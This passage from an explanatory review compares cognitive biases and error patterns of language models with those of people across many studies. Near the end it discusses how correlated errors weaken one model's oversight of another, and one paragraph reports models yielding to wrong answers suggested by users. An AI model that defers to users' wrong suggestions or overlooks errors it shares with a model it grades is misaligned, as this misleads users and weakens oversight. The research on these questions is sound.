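Here μ is a constant, which Bini and colleagues set to zero, and ε<sub>t</sub> is a random shock. The persistence, ρ, is the fraction of the last value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to believe such series are more persistent than they are. Someone who thought ρ was 0.6 would forecast 30.

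Only the six of the twelve models that could read charts took part. They saw the first 40 values of a simulated series and made five rounds of forecasts, with a new value added each time. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value with roughly the right persistence. Their smaller versions overestimated persistence, especially when it was low, as people do.

But the large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. When the prompt described the type of process that generated the series, they overestimated it even for the next value, though the same information doesn't change people's forecasts. So Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score on the ten belief questions didn't carry over to every task about beliefs.

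In the second experiment, the six models were shown price charts for 1,000 real shares and asked how much of 1,000 units of money they would invest in each. People invest more when the parts of the chart that catch the eye show high returns. The relationship between these eye-catching returns and investment was more positive for the larger models than for the smaller ones, although for GPT the difference was not statistically significant on the main measure. Both Gemini models invested less when the eye-catching returns were high, the opposite of what people do, but the effect was weaker in the larger model.

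### Whether a risk preference is an error

Expected utility theory allows a person to choose either the safe option or the gamble, and rules out only switching between them. Even switching doesn't change how much money the person ends up with on average, which is 1,500 dollars under both options.

Bini and colleagues apply a stricter standard than this. They class gambling both times as "other" because they expect a rational agent to avoid risk, although expected utility theory allows someone who enjoys risk to make both choices.

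The human answer is also easier to call an error on some preference questions than on others. All four large models showed ambiguity aversion in every attempt, preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. A person with this preference violates expected utility theory but hasn't necessarily miscalculated anything. By contrast, someone who ignores how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test result has got a probability wrong.

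The human-like answers on preferences are therefore weak evidence that models became less accurate. They are better evidence about robustness, which is how reliable a model remains when circumstances change slightly. If two clients asked for advice about the same final sums, one describing them as gains and the other as losses, a model that answered as GPT-4 did would tell the first to play safe and the second to gamble. This inconsistency is a problem for the clients, whatever level of risk is right for them.

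### Forty-five models and eight biases

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested many more models, mostly with new questions. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, filled in each one 25 times with different specifics, and presented every version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models, testing some at several temperatures.

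Every model gave biased answers, with shares ranging from 17.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Knipper and colleagues report that a size above 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases". Elsewhere they write that it reduces bias by up to 39.5%, which is a different claim. They don't explain how they calculated the figure.

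The number equals 57.3 minus 17.8, the gap in percentage points between the most and the least biased model. If it comes from that subtraction, it isn't a share of cases, and it doesn't measure the effect of model size either. The two models come from different companies, only the OpenAI model was trained to reason at length, and OpenAI hasn't published its size.

The Qwen2.5 family gives a better idea of the effect of size because it includes seven models of the same generation. The table shows the share of biased answers across all eight biases and for three of them. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and representativeness bias means judging it by how well it fits a stereotype.

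| Parameters (billions) | All eight biases | Availability | Prospect theory | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 51% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 41% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 39% | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| 14 | 34% | 7% | 36% | 61% |
| 32 | 31% | 5% | 34% | 60% |
| 72 | 31% | 2% | 37% | 60% |

Availability bias almost disappeared in the larger models, but representativeness bias didn't fall. Across all models, size explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for representativeness bias and about 20% for interpretation bias (reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event).

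Training a model to reason may reduce bias more than making it larger. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave biased answers 20% of the time, compared with 31% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. For framing, the rates were 18% and 40%. But across all the models, Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning explained much of the variation only for framing.

Bias scores can fall across successive models even if none of them had the bias. The smallest models may have been guessing, and a model that picks at random between two options will choose the biased one half the time. As models learn to follow the questions, they guess less and the score falls. Knipper and colleagues also count irrelevant answers as unbiased, so a model can score low without answering correctly.

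Some of the scoring depends on disputable standards for what counts as bias. In one of their examples, one person wears overalls and boots, another wears dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is who is the therapist and who is the electrician. Picking the second person as the therapist counts as biased because both are supposed to be equally likely. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so the stereotyped answer could be the better guess. The right answer is clearer in their framing example, where one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon is a mistake if success means that the patient survives, because the first surgeon's success rate is then 89%.

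Disputable standards of rationality may also explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Bini and colleagues, who found that larger models were less rational about preferences. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers showing a prospect theory bias (giving too much weight to possible losses) fell from 59% to 37% as the models grew. Knipper and colleagues give the example of choosing between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count the safe choice as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. Yet a person who dislikes risk may prefer the safe 100 without violating expected utility theory. A model that always avoided risk would therefore seem biased in this example but rational in the test by Bini and colleagues.

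### Biases that are stronger in models or depend on language

Models can also show a human bias more strongly than people do. Uhler and colleagues studied addition bias, the tendency to improve things by adding parts even when removing some would work as well or better. In six experiments that involved making patterns symmetrical and revising summaries, they compared 1,339 people with 1,760 outputs from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both models favoured addition more than people did.

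Efficiency also affected the models differently than it affected people. People added less often when removing something was the more efficient solution, whereas GPT-4 added more often. GPT-4o resembled people when it revised text, but efficiency made no difference to how it changed the patterns. Counting wrong answers would show that people and models share a bias, but not that it appears under different conditions.

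Addition bias fits the imitation argument well. Uhler and colleagues cite studies that found that English texts use words for increases more often than words for decreases, and that GPT-3 favoured additive continuations. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o in separate studies with different designs and temperature settings, so their own results don't show whether the bias weakened from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

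Other biases seem to occur only in models. In a study of moral decisions, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a "yes-no bias", in which the model tends to answer with one of the two words whatever the question. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) lists it among the biases that researchers have found only in language models.

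In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tasks on availability and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in English, Hebrew and Russian. They compared 1,521 answers from the models with 507 from people. The models did consistently better than people on a task that required deduction from a rule, but made errors resembling human ones on tasks that encourage the use of a rule of thumb. The size of these effects differed between languages and between models.

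These differences make it hard to say that a model has or lacks a given bias. If a model had learned a general method for avoiding the bias, translating the questions should make little difference. Most earlier studies used only English, which has far more training text than Hebrew, so their results may not apply to people who use a model in another language.

### Familiar questions and altered ones

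Models may have read the questions from classic experiments, along with explanations of the right answers, and this becomes more likely as training data grows. Binz and Schulz had already warned of this with GPT-3, and it could account for much of the improvement on famous questions.

Avena and colleagues tested the possibility with models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They used each model with and without written reasoning and asked every question four times. They also gave recent models the classic psychological tests and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported, but they published no data for this. Their detailed results are for probability problems.

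The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 59% on 20 problems where intuition tends to mislead. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the 20 problems, at 84%. Many of those problems needed only elementary probability. Reasoning generally helped on them but made little difference on the standard exercises.

They also compared well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that had the same structure but a different story. The models solved almost all the originals, apart from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, performance fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original problem, so truly unfamiliar problems may reduce performance further.

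One altered problem, a version of the Monty Hall problem, had a different answer from the original. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, although many people think it makes no difference.

In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune to its owner. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a door at random from those that the contestant didn't choose and that hide a sheep, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. Suppose that this game takes place 600 times:

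| Behind the chosen door | Games | Games in which the host shows the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| The valuable sheep | 200 | 200 |
| The ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 |
| The car | 200 | 100 |

The contestant is in one of the 300 games in the last column, and in 200 of them the valuable sheep is behind the door the contestant already chose, so it is better to stay. Several models answered that the contestant should switch, which is the correct answer to the famous problem but not to this one.

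This differs from the usual human error on the original problem, which is to think that switching makes no difference. The models seem to have reproduced a correct solution to a more familiar problem. This resembles the finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4 did better on common ciphers than on rare ones. A person who had memorised the Monty Hall solution might make the same mistake, but Avena and colleagues had no human comparison group. They also didn't sort the wrong answers into human-like and other types, so the 59% doesn't measure the mix of errors.

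Misleading suggestions lowered accuracy further. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's opinion, chosen to match a typical human bias, accuracy fell by 11% relative to the earlier results. It fell by 7% when they also added a faulty argument they had written, and by 34% (for example, from 60% to about 40%) when they instead used a wrong answer and explanation that one of the models had produced. Every model did worse with this kind of suggestion, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect.

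Familiarity could also explain part of the contrast between preferences and beliefs in Bini and colleagues' study. Texts about the gambler's fallacy usually explain the right answer, while texts about risk preferences often report what most people choose. A model that remembered more of this literature would be more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences. Consistent with this, the models' answers became more human-like when the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings to the prompt.

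But memorization can't be the whole explanation. Bini and colleagues generated their forecasting series at random, so no model had seen them, and larger models still forecast the next value better than smaller ones. In new scenarios that Knipper and colleagues wrote, availability bias also fell steeply as model size increased.

### Less bias and better decisions

Dentella and colleagues argue, in a comment that presents no new data, that even a real fall in bias might not improve a model's decisions. They object to the assumptions that cognitive biases do only harm and that a model without them would be neutral.

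They argue against the first by saying that a bias can be a useful response to a situation. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. But a doctor may choose the wording with the alternatives in mind, and so give the patient useful information. Rules of thumb also work well in many circumstances, and their usefulness varies between people and cultures.

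They argue against the second with the example of a self-driving car that is heading towards three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would continue straight. Removing that bias means deciding that the car should turn, which is a moral judgement rather than a neutral correction. Developers who choose which biases to remove are therefore also choosing between values that not everyone shares.

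These arguments apply better to preferences than to beliefs. No calculation can settle how much risk a person should take, but a probability can be wrong regardless of the person's values. A rough estimate may still be good enough for someone who lacks the time or information to do better. This defence doesn't apply to a model that has all the numbers for a dice problem, but it may apply to one that advises a patient without important information.

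A model can also avoid a bias and still be wrong. Bini and colleagues tested for base rate neglect, the failure to consider how common something is, by asking for a probability. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer in only 10 of 100 attempts, but it never gave the right answer. A researcher who counted only human-like errors would conclude that it avoided the bias 90% of the time.

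## Comparing the wrong answers of people and models

Most of the classic experiments measure how often a model gives one well-known wrong answer. A broader comparison includes all the mistakes that people and models make on the same items.

### Failing on the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, the measure of shared difficulty described earlier, to compare people with image-recognition systems. If two systems have accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both will be wrong on this share of the items:

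c<sub>exp</sub> = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the observed agreement, c<sub>obs</sub>:

κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

It is 0 if the systems agree only as often as chance predicts, 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and negative if they agree less often than chance predicts. Suppose that a person and a model classify the same 100 images:

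| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

The person and the model are both right on 62 of the 100 images and both wrong on 12, so they agree on 74. The person is right on 80 and the model on 70, so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Error consistency is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

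The two accuracies also limit how high κ can go. Suppose the model improved to 98 right answers, and the person also missed the two images it still got wrong. The person would share both of the model's errors, but κ would be only 0.15, because the person would also miss 18 images that the model got right. Once a model is more accurate than people, a falling κ doesn't show that its remaining errors are less human-like. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to rescale κ between its lowest and highest possible values to separate it from accuracy, but uses the standard measure.

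Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks with people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged 0.33 between two people on these pictures, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. More accurate networks were no closer to people on these pictures or on line drawings, though they were closer on silhouettes and further away on ordinary photographs.

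The gap has since narrowed. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised a network's κ from 0.28 to 0.37 on a larger set of tests just by blurring the pictures, which halved the remaining distance to the level of agreement between people. Human vision is not very sensitive to fine detail at such short viewing times, so part of the earlier difference probably came from detail that the network used and people hardly saw.

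A gap remains, however. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests newer networks on other kinds of distortion, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* found that no model came close to the overall agreement between people, although models that combine vision and language were the most consistently similar to people. But when a person and a model both mislabeled a moderately distorted picture, several models chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as another person would. So image-recognition systems can fail on different pictures than people do and still make similar mistakes on the pictures that both get wrong.

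### A theory that predicts fallacies

To make the same comparison for reasoning, researchers need to know which wrong answers people give. They can collect them from people, or use a theory that predicts them. The philosopher Philipp Koralus and his colleagues developed one such theory, the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). A card problem illustrates it:

- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
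- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* cites experimental data in which 60% of people said yes. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because both statements would be true if John had a queen, Peter a jack and Sally a king, while Mary had no ace.

According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about whether they are in the situation with Mary's ace and a king or the one with John's queen and a jack, and then treat "Sally has a king" as an answer. In the formal version, a reasoner keeps the alternatives that share the most elements with the new information and drops the rest. Only the situation with Mary's ace includes a king, so the reasoner drops the one with John's queen and concludes that Mary has an ace.

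Asking a further question can prevent the mistake. If a reasoner asks whether someone might also have a king when John has a queen, they have to consider two versions of that situation, one with a king and one without. Sally having a king then fits both the situation where Mary has an ace and one version of the situation where John has a queen, so the reasoner rules out neither possibility. Koralus has proved that conclusions are logically correct if they would survive any further question.

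The same procedure often gives the right answer straight away. Someone who hears "if it rains, the street is wet" may ask whether it is raining and the street is wet, or it is not raining. Learning that it is raining leaves only the first possibility, so they correctly conclude that the street is wet. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica conclude that a model could pick up human fallacies even from text in which most of the reasoning is correct, because good and bad reasoning follow the same pattern. The imitation argument, by contrast, requires people to write their mistakes down. Testing their conclusion directly would require training a model on text without the fallacies, which neither study below did.

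### From three models to thirty-eight

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 on 61 problems from Koralus's book about the theory. For each problem, they asked what, if anything, follows from the statements, and separately whether the conclusion predicted by the theory follows. The table gives the percentages they reported for correct answers and predicted fallacies. The rows for other wrong answers give the remainder, assuming that no answer counted as both correct and fallacious.

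| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What follows?* Correct | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Predicted fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Other wrong answer | 26% | 19% | 2% |
| *Does this follow?* Correct | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Predicted fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Other wrong answer | 34% | 25% | 8% |

When the models had to produce a conclusion, GPT-3 made human-like errors on 11 of the 61 problems and GPT-4 on 21, even though GPT-4 was right more often. This increase is stronger evidence of convergence with human errors than a rise in their share of the wrong answers would be. When the models only had to judge a conclusion, the number of human-like errors hardly changed, but their share of the wrong answers doubled, from about 35% to 71%, because other errors became rare.

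These results are now mainly of historical interest. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica collected only one answer per problem for each way of asking, so a difference of ten problems could partly be due to chance, although it was statistically significant. They also marked an answer correct if the right conclusion appeared anywhere in it, which they say inflated the score of GPT-3, since it often gave nonsensical justifications. Many of the problems were versions of problems from famous experiments, which the models could have memorized.

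*Theory-Grounded Evaluation*, which Koralus co-wrote, addressed the last problem by generating new questions with a computer program. The program started from standard forms of argument and altered them at random, for example by adding a negation or another possibility. It kept adding statements until the theory predicted a single definite conclusion that was a logical fallacy. The researchers then worded the problems around twelve themes, such as alchemy or imaginary psychic powers, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed.

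One problem stated that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and that asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. But the first statement adds no information, and asteroid B could be the only one visible. To score such answers, the researchers had another language model translate them into formal notation. One program then checked whether the conclusion was logically valid, and another checked whether the theory predicted it.

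Across 383 problems, the predicted fallacies tended to make up a larger share of the wrong answers from more capable models. The researchers measured capability by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The rank correlation between that score and the share of predicted fallacies was 0.360 (p = 0.0265), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both put the models in the same order. The researchers found a similar relationship when they measured capability by estimated training computation, for the 19 models with estimates, and by a set of standard benchmarks, for nine models.

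On average, the models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly, and accuracy was almost unrelated to capability. If the error rate stays the same while the human-like share of errors rises, the number of human-like errors should rise too. The researchers found no statistically significant trend in that number. The study therefore supports the claim that the mix of errors changes with capability, but not the stronger claim that more capable models commit more human fallacies.

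The flat accuracy is limited evidence about how well models reason overall, because the theory predicted a fallacy on every problem in the set. The set included no problems where the same way of reasoning leads to the right answer. A model could improve at most kinds of reasoning and still do no better on these problems.

The models also had little opportunity to think, because the researchers limited reasoning models to 2,400 reasoning tokens and the published prompts told models to answer immediately. According to the theory, a reasoner avoids fallacies by asking further questions, which takes time for a person and tokens for a model. The same models might therefore commit fewer fallacies without the limit. Even under these conditions, the best model got 91.7% of the problems right.

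The researchers also didn't give the 383 problems to people. They counted an error as human-like if the theory predicted it, which is reasonable for patterns that psychologists have tested but less certain for long combinations of statements about dream creatures. The theory might predict capable models' answers to such problems better than people's.

The researchers did find that the models responded to the order of the statements, as people do. According to the theory, people commit fewer fallacies when the order is reversed, because it is harder to treat a statement as an answer before the question has come up. Reversing the order corrected between 20% and 88% of the fallacies, depending on the model, and the change was statistically significant for most models. But some of the improvement may have other causes, because a model may change its answer when asked the same question again,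 and in the published example the reversed problem also had a different theme.

Finally, a correlation across models from many companies can't establish a cause. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained stronger models on more examples of faulty human reasoning, or that post-training on human ratings may have made the models reason more similarly. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the trend continued in the much stronger reasoning models that followed.

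### Rules behind wrong answers

LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers to grid puzzles with those of two openly available reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The human errors came from an existing collection of answers from more than 1,700 people, which contained 6,261 different wrong grids after the researchers removed near misses, blank answers and copies of the input. They ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which changes how much it writes before answering.

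They tried to explain each error by looking for small edits to a correct program that would make it produce the same wrong grid. A language model made fifteen attempts at this for each error, changing up to two, four or eight lines. An edited program counted only if its output matched the wrong grid, though in larger grids up to two cells could differ.

In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue, but many people coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third. The program that reproduces their answer correctly colours one shape red but selects it by the wrong attribute, its position rather than how common it is. Of the human errors that the programs could reproduce, 45.2% were of this type.

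Programs for wrong answers also tended to be shorter than the correct ones. The editing method could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also applied it to correct grids as a control. Programs for correct grids were 5.2% shorter than the originals, while those for human errors were 19.1% shorter. The difference of about 14 percentage points suggests that people settled for rules that were too simple. The same pattern appeared in the models:

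| | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | Shortening beyond the control | Wrong attribute, among errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 49% | 14 points | 45% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 63% | 29 points | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 23 points | 49% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 54% | 19 points | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 | 81% | 51% | 12 points | 64% |

The shortening figures for the models come from 56 puzzles on which people and all the models made errors, while the human figure comes from a larger set, so they are only roughly comparable. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS made fewer errors, and the rules behind its remaining errors were less simplified and explained more of the evidence. About 20% of the reproduced errors from GPT-OSS at low effort followed a rule that fitted some but not all of the examples, compared with 40% for Qwen3.5.

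Wrong-attribute errors, the most common type of human error, also made up a larger share of GPT-OSS's errors at high effort than at low effort, even though there were fewer of them. The model attempted the same puzzles equally often at each level of effort. LeGris and colleagues could reproduce 1,565 of its errors at low effort and 355 at high effort. Applying the percentages in the table to these totals gives roughly 670 wrong-attribute errors at low effort and 220 at high effort, a drop of about two-thirds.

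LeGris and colleagues also tested whether statistical classifiers could tell human errors from machine errors by counting the operations in the programs. They scored each classifier by how often it would correctly order a random pair of errors, one human and one from a model, which guessing would do half the time. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort. For GPT-OSS at high effort and for Qwen3.5, they scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance.

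This could mean that errors become more human-like as models improve, or that the classifiers had too little information, because the stronger models made fewer errors and counts of operations describe a program only crudely. All the models still differed from people in some ways. Programs for the models' errors added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10 to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring.

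Even where the wrong rules looked similar, people and models had trouble with different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between the success rates of people and of each model was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Three of the four sets of model results came from GPT-OSS at different levels of effort, which may explain some of the closer agreement. Shared weaknesses would make it risky to have one model check another.

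The method reproduced only about half of the errors, and it may miss mistakes in which someone made the rule too complicated, because it can't add lines. A language model also assigned the errors to types. In a test on 148 artificial errors of known type, the full procedure identified the right type up to 76% of the time. The most capable models now solve nearly all puzzles of this kind, so these results describe weaker models.

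*The Shared Word* (2026) groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Most models did better on puzzles that people found easier. For example, Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that people got wrong all three times and 47% of those they got right all three times. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people always got wrong when it ran at its maximum setting. The researchers looked through these puzzles and couldn't find a single explanation. If a model solves most of the items that people get wrong, an item's difficulty for people is much less useful for predicting whether the model will fail on it.

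### One-word changes in everyday scenes

Models and people may match more closely on questions about ordinary life, because the training text contains so much about it. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with a missing word and two possible answers. In the soup example described earlier, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer depends on whether the soup is on the stove or the table.

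People chose the intended answer 71% of the time, and details that should make no difference had large effects. For example, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People also did slightly better on questions about being north or south of a city than about being north or south of a nearby painting.

In a second group of 70 people, Studdiford and Lupyan repeated some of the questions that a participant had got wrong. People often made the same error again, so these errors were not just lapses of attention. Some of the questions are ambiguous, however. A stew that has already cooled to room temperature will not get colder, and a reader might assume that the stove was mentioned because it matters. The wrong answer may sometimes reflect a reasonable guess about what the scene is meant to describe.

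Many models did poorly on the same scenes. Of the 46 models, gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. When the researchers divided the questions into 22 groups by subject and format, its results across the groups had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. This figure overstates how closely a typical model resembles people, because it comes from the best match and the correlation for individual questions was lower.

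Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models by examining attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Some heads responded mainly to the particular things in a scene, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation that determines the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that responded to particular things made gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's, while switching off those that responded to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random.

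This evidence about process indicates that the model's resemblance to people depends more on associations with specific content than on an abstract understanding of the scene. The researchers found the same pattern in the fifteen models they examined most closely. The argument is less direct for people, because their answers depend on the same irrelevant details, which fits pattern matching, but other processes could produce the same behaviour.

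The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched human responses less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Each question had only two possible answers, so the results can't show whether the remaining errors have become more human in kind. But at most 10% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 13% of GPT-5.2's could be human-like errors, while people got 29% wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that such models have learned better patterns rather than more abstract ones, but they couldn't inspect the models' internal workings.

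## Errors that models share with one another

Results from the grid puzzles suggested that models fail more like one another than like people, but most came from a single model. Studies of many more models have measured how often models make the same mistakes, and a few have tested whether people can correct those mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on a set of four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on harder questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

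Pairs of models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these links. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their measure extends error consistency by comparing the answers themselves, not just whether they were right, and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. If p<sub>1</sub>(o) and p<sub>2</sub>(o) are the probabilities that two models give to option o, the observed agreement on a question is

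Σ<sub>o</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(o) · p<sub>2</sub>(o)

This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and another splits it 49 to 51. Error consistency would treat them as opposites because one is right and the other wrong, but the new measure shows that they hardly differ.

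Goel and colleagues average this agreement over all questions and correct it for chance in the same way as error consistency. To calculate the chance level, they assume that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each give the right answer an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions, the chance level is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 0.41. If their observed agreement were 0.70, they would score (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49.

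They applied the measure to 130 models on two broad tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, since one company's models may be copies or extensions of each other. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. The data came from a leaderboard that Kim and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

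Stronger models make fewer errors, so their errors can become more similar without the number of shared errors rising. But the errors they share limit how well one model can check another. Kim and colleagues found that when a model grades others by its own answers, it overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. Users who treat agreement between models as a sign of correctness face the same problem.

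### Tests on models of 2026

When one wrong option is especially tempting, unrelated models will choose it more often than predicted by the chance formula, which assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They asked each model the questions from ten tests five times. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to a particular wrong answer.

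Agreement remained above chance, at about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was about the same for the pairs of models whose answers to separate open-ended prompts were most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose answers were least similar. Similarity in text patterns, measured by how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together, tracked agreement better. Agreement was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar.

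The correction accounts for tempting answers, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder for every model. Much of the 0.14 could therefore come from models failing on the same hard questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. The 67 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%, which suggests that some problems are hard for all the models in a way that comparing pairs doesn't capture.

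The format of the questions had a large effect. The models never all missed the same multiple-choice question from a graduate-level science test, but when Chen removed the answer options, they all missed the same 10 out of 79. Chen concludes that whether models fail together depends on how open-ended the task is. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, because fifty models picking at random from four options would almost never all be wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide gaps that models share. But even when every model misses a question, they may not all give the same wrong answer.

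Numerical estimates are better evidence for that, because they can be wrong in either direction and by any amount. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, averaging 30 models would reduce the error only about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

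### Four explanations for shared errors

Models may share errors because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues attribute linked behaviour across model families to shared training text, similar post-training and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with post-training playing a role. They also found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual model architecture, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

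If models share errors because they learned from the same text, those errors may also be human. For example, two models may both repeat a popular misconception that people wrote in that text. None of the studies of shared errors above compared the models' wrong answers with people's, so they can't show that models fail in ways that people don't.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause, and their effect grows as models improve. Suppose a test has four-option questions, the key is wrong for 2% of them, and two models make unrelated mistakes. If each model is really right 50% of the time, they will give the same answer on 34% of the questions where the key marks both wrong, which is close to chance. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 68%, because both models actually got most of those questions right.

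Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the agreement among weaker models. In Goel and colleagues' study, for example, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 51% of a large set of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a few wrong keys would make up a small part of its apparent errors. Wrong keys matter more for Chen's 17 problems, since every good model would appear to fail a problem whose key is wrong.

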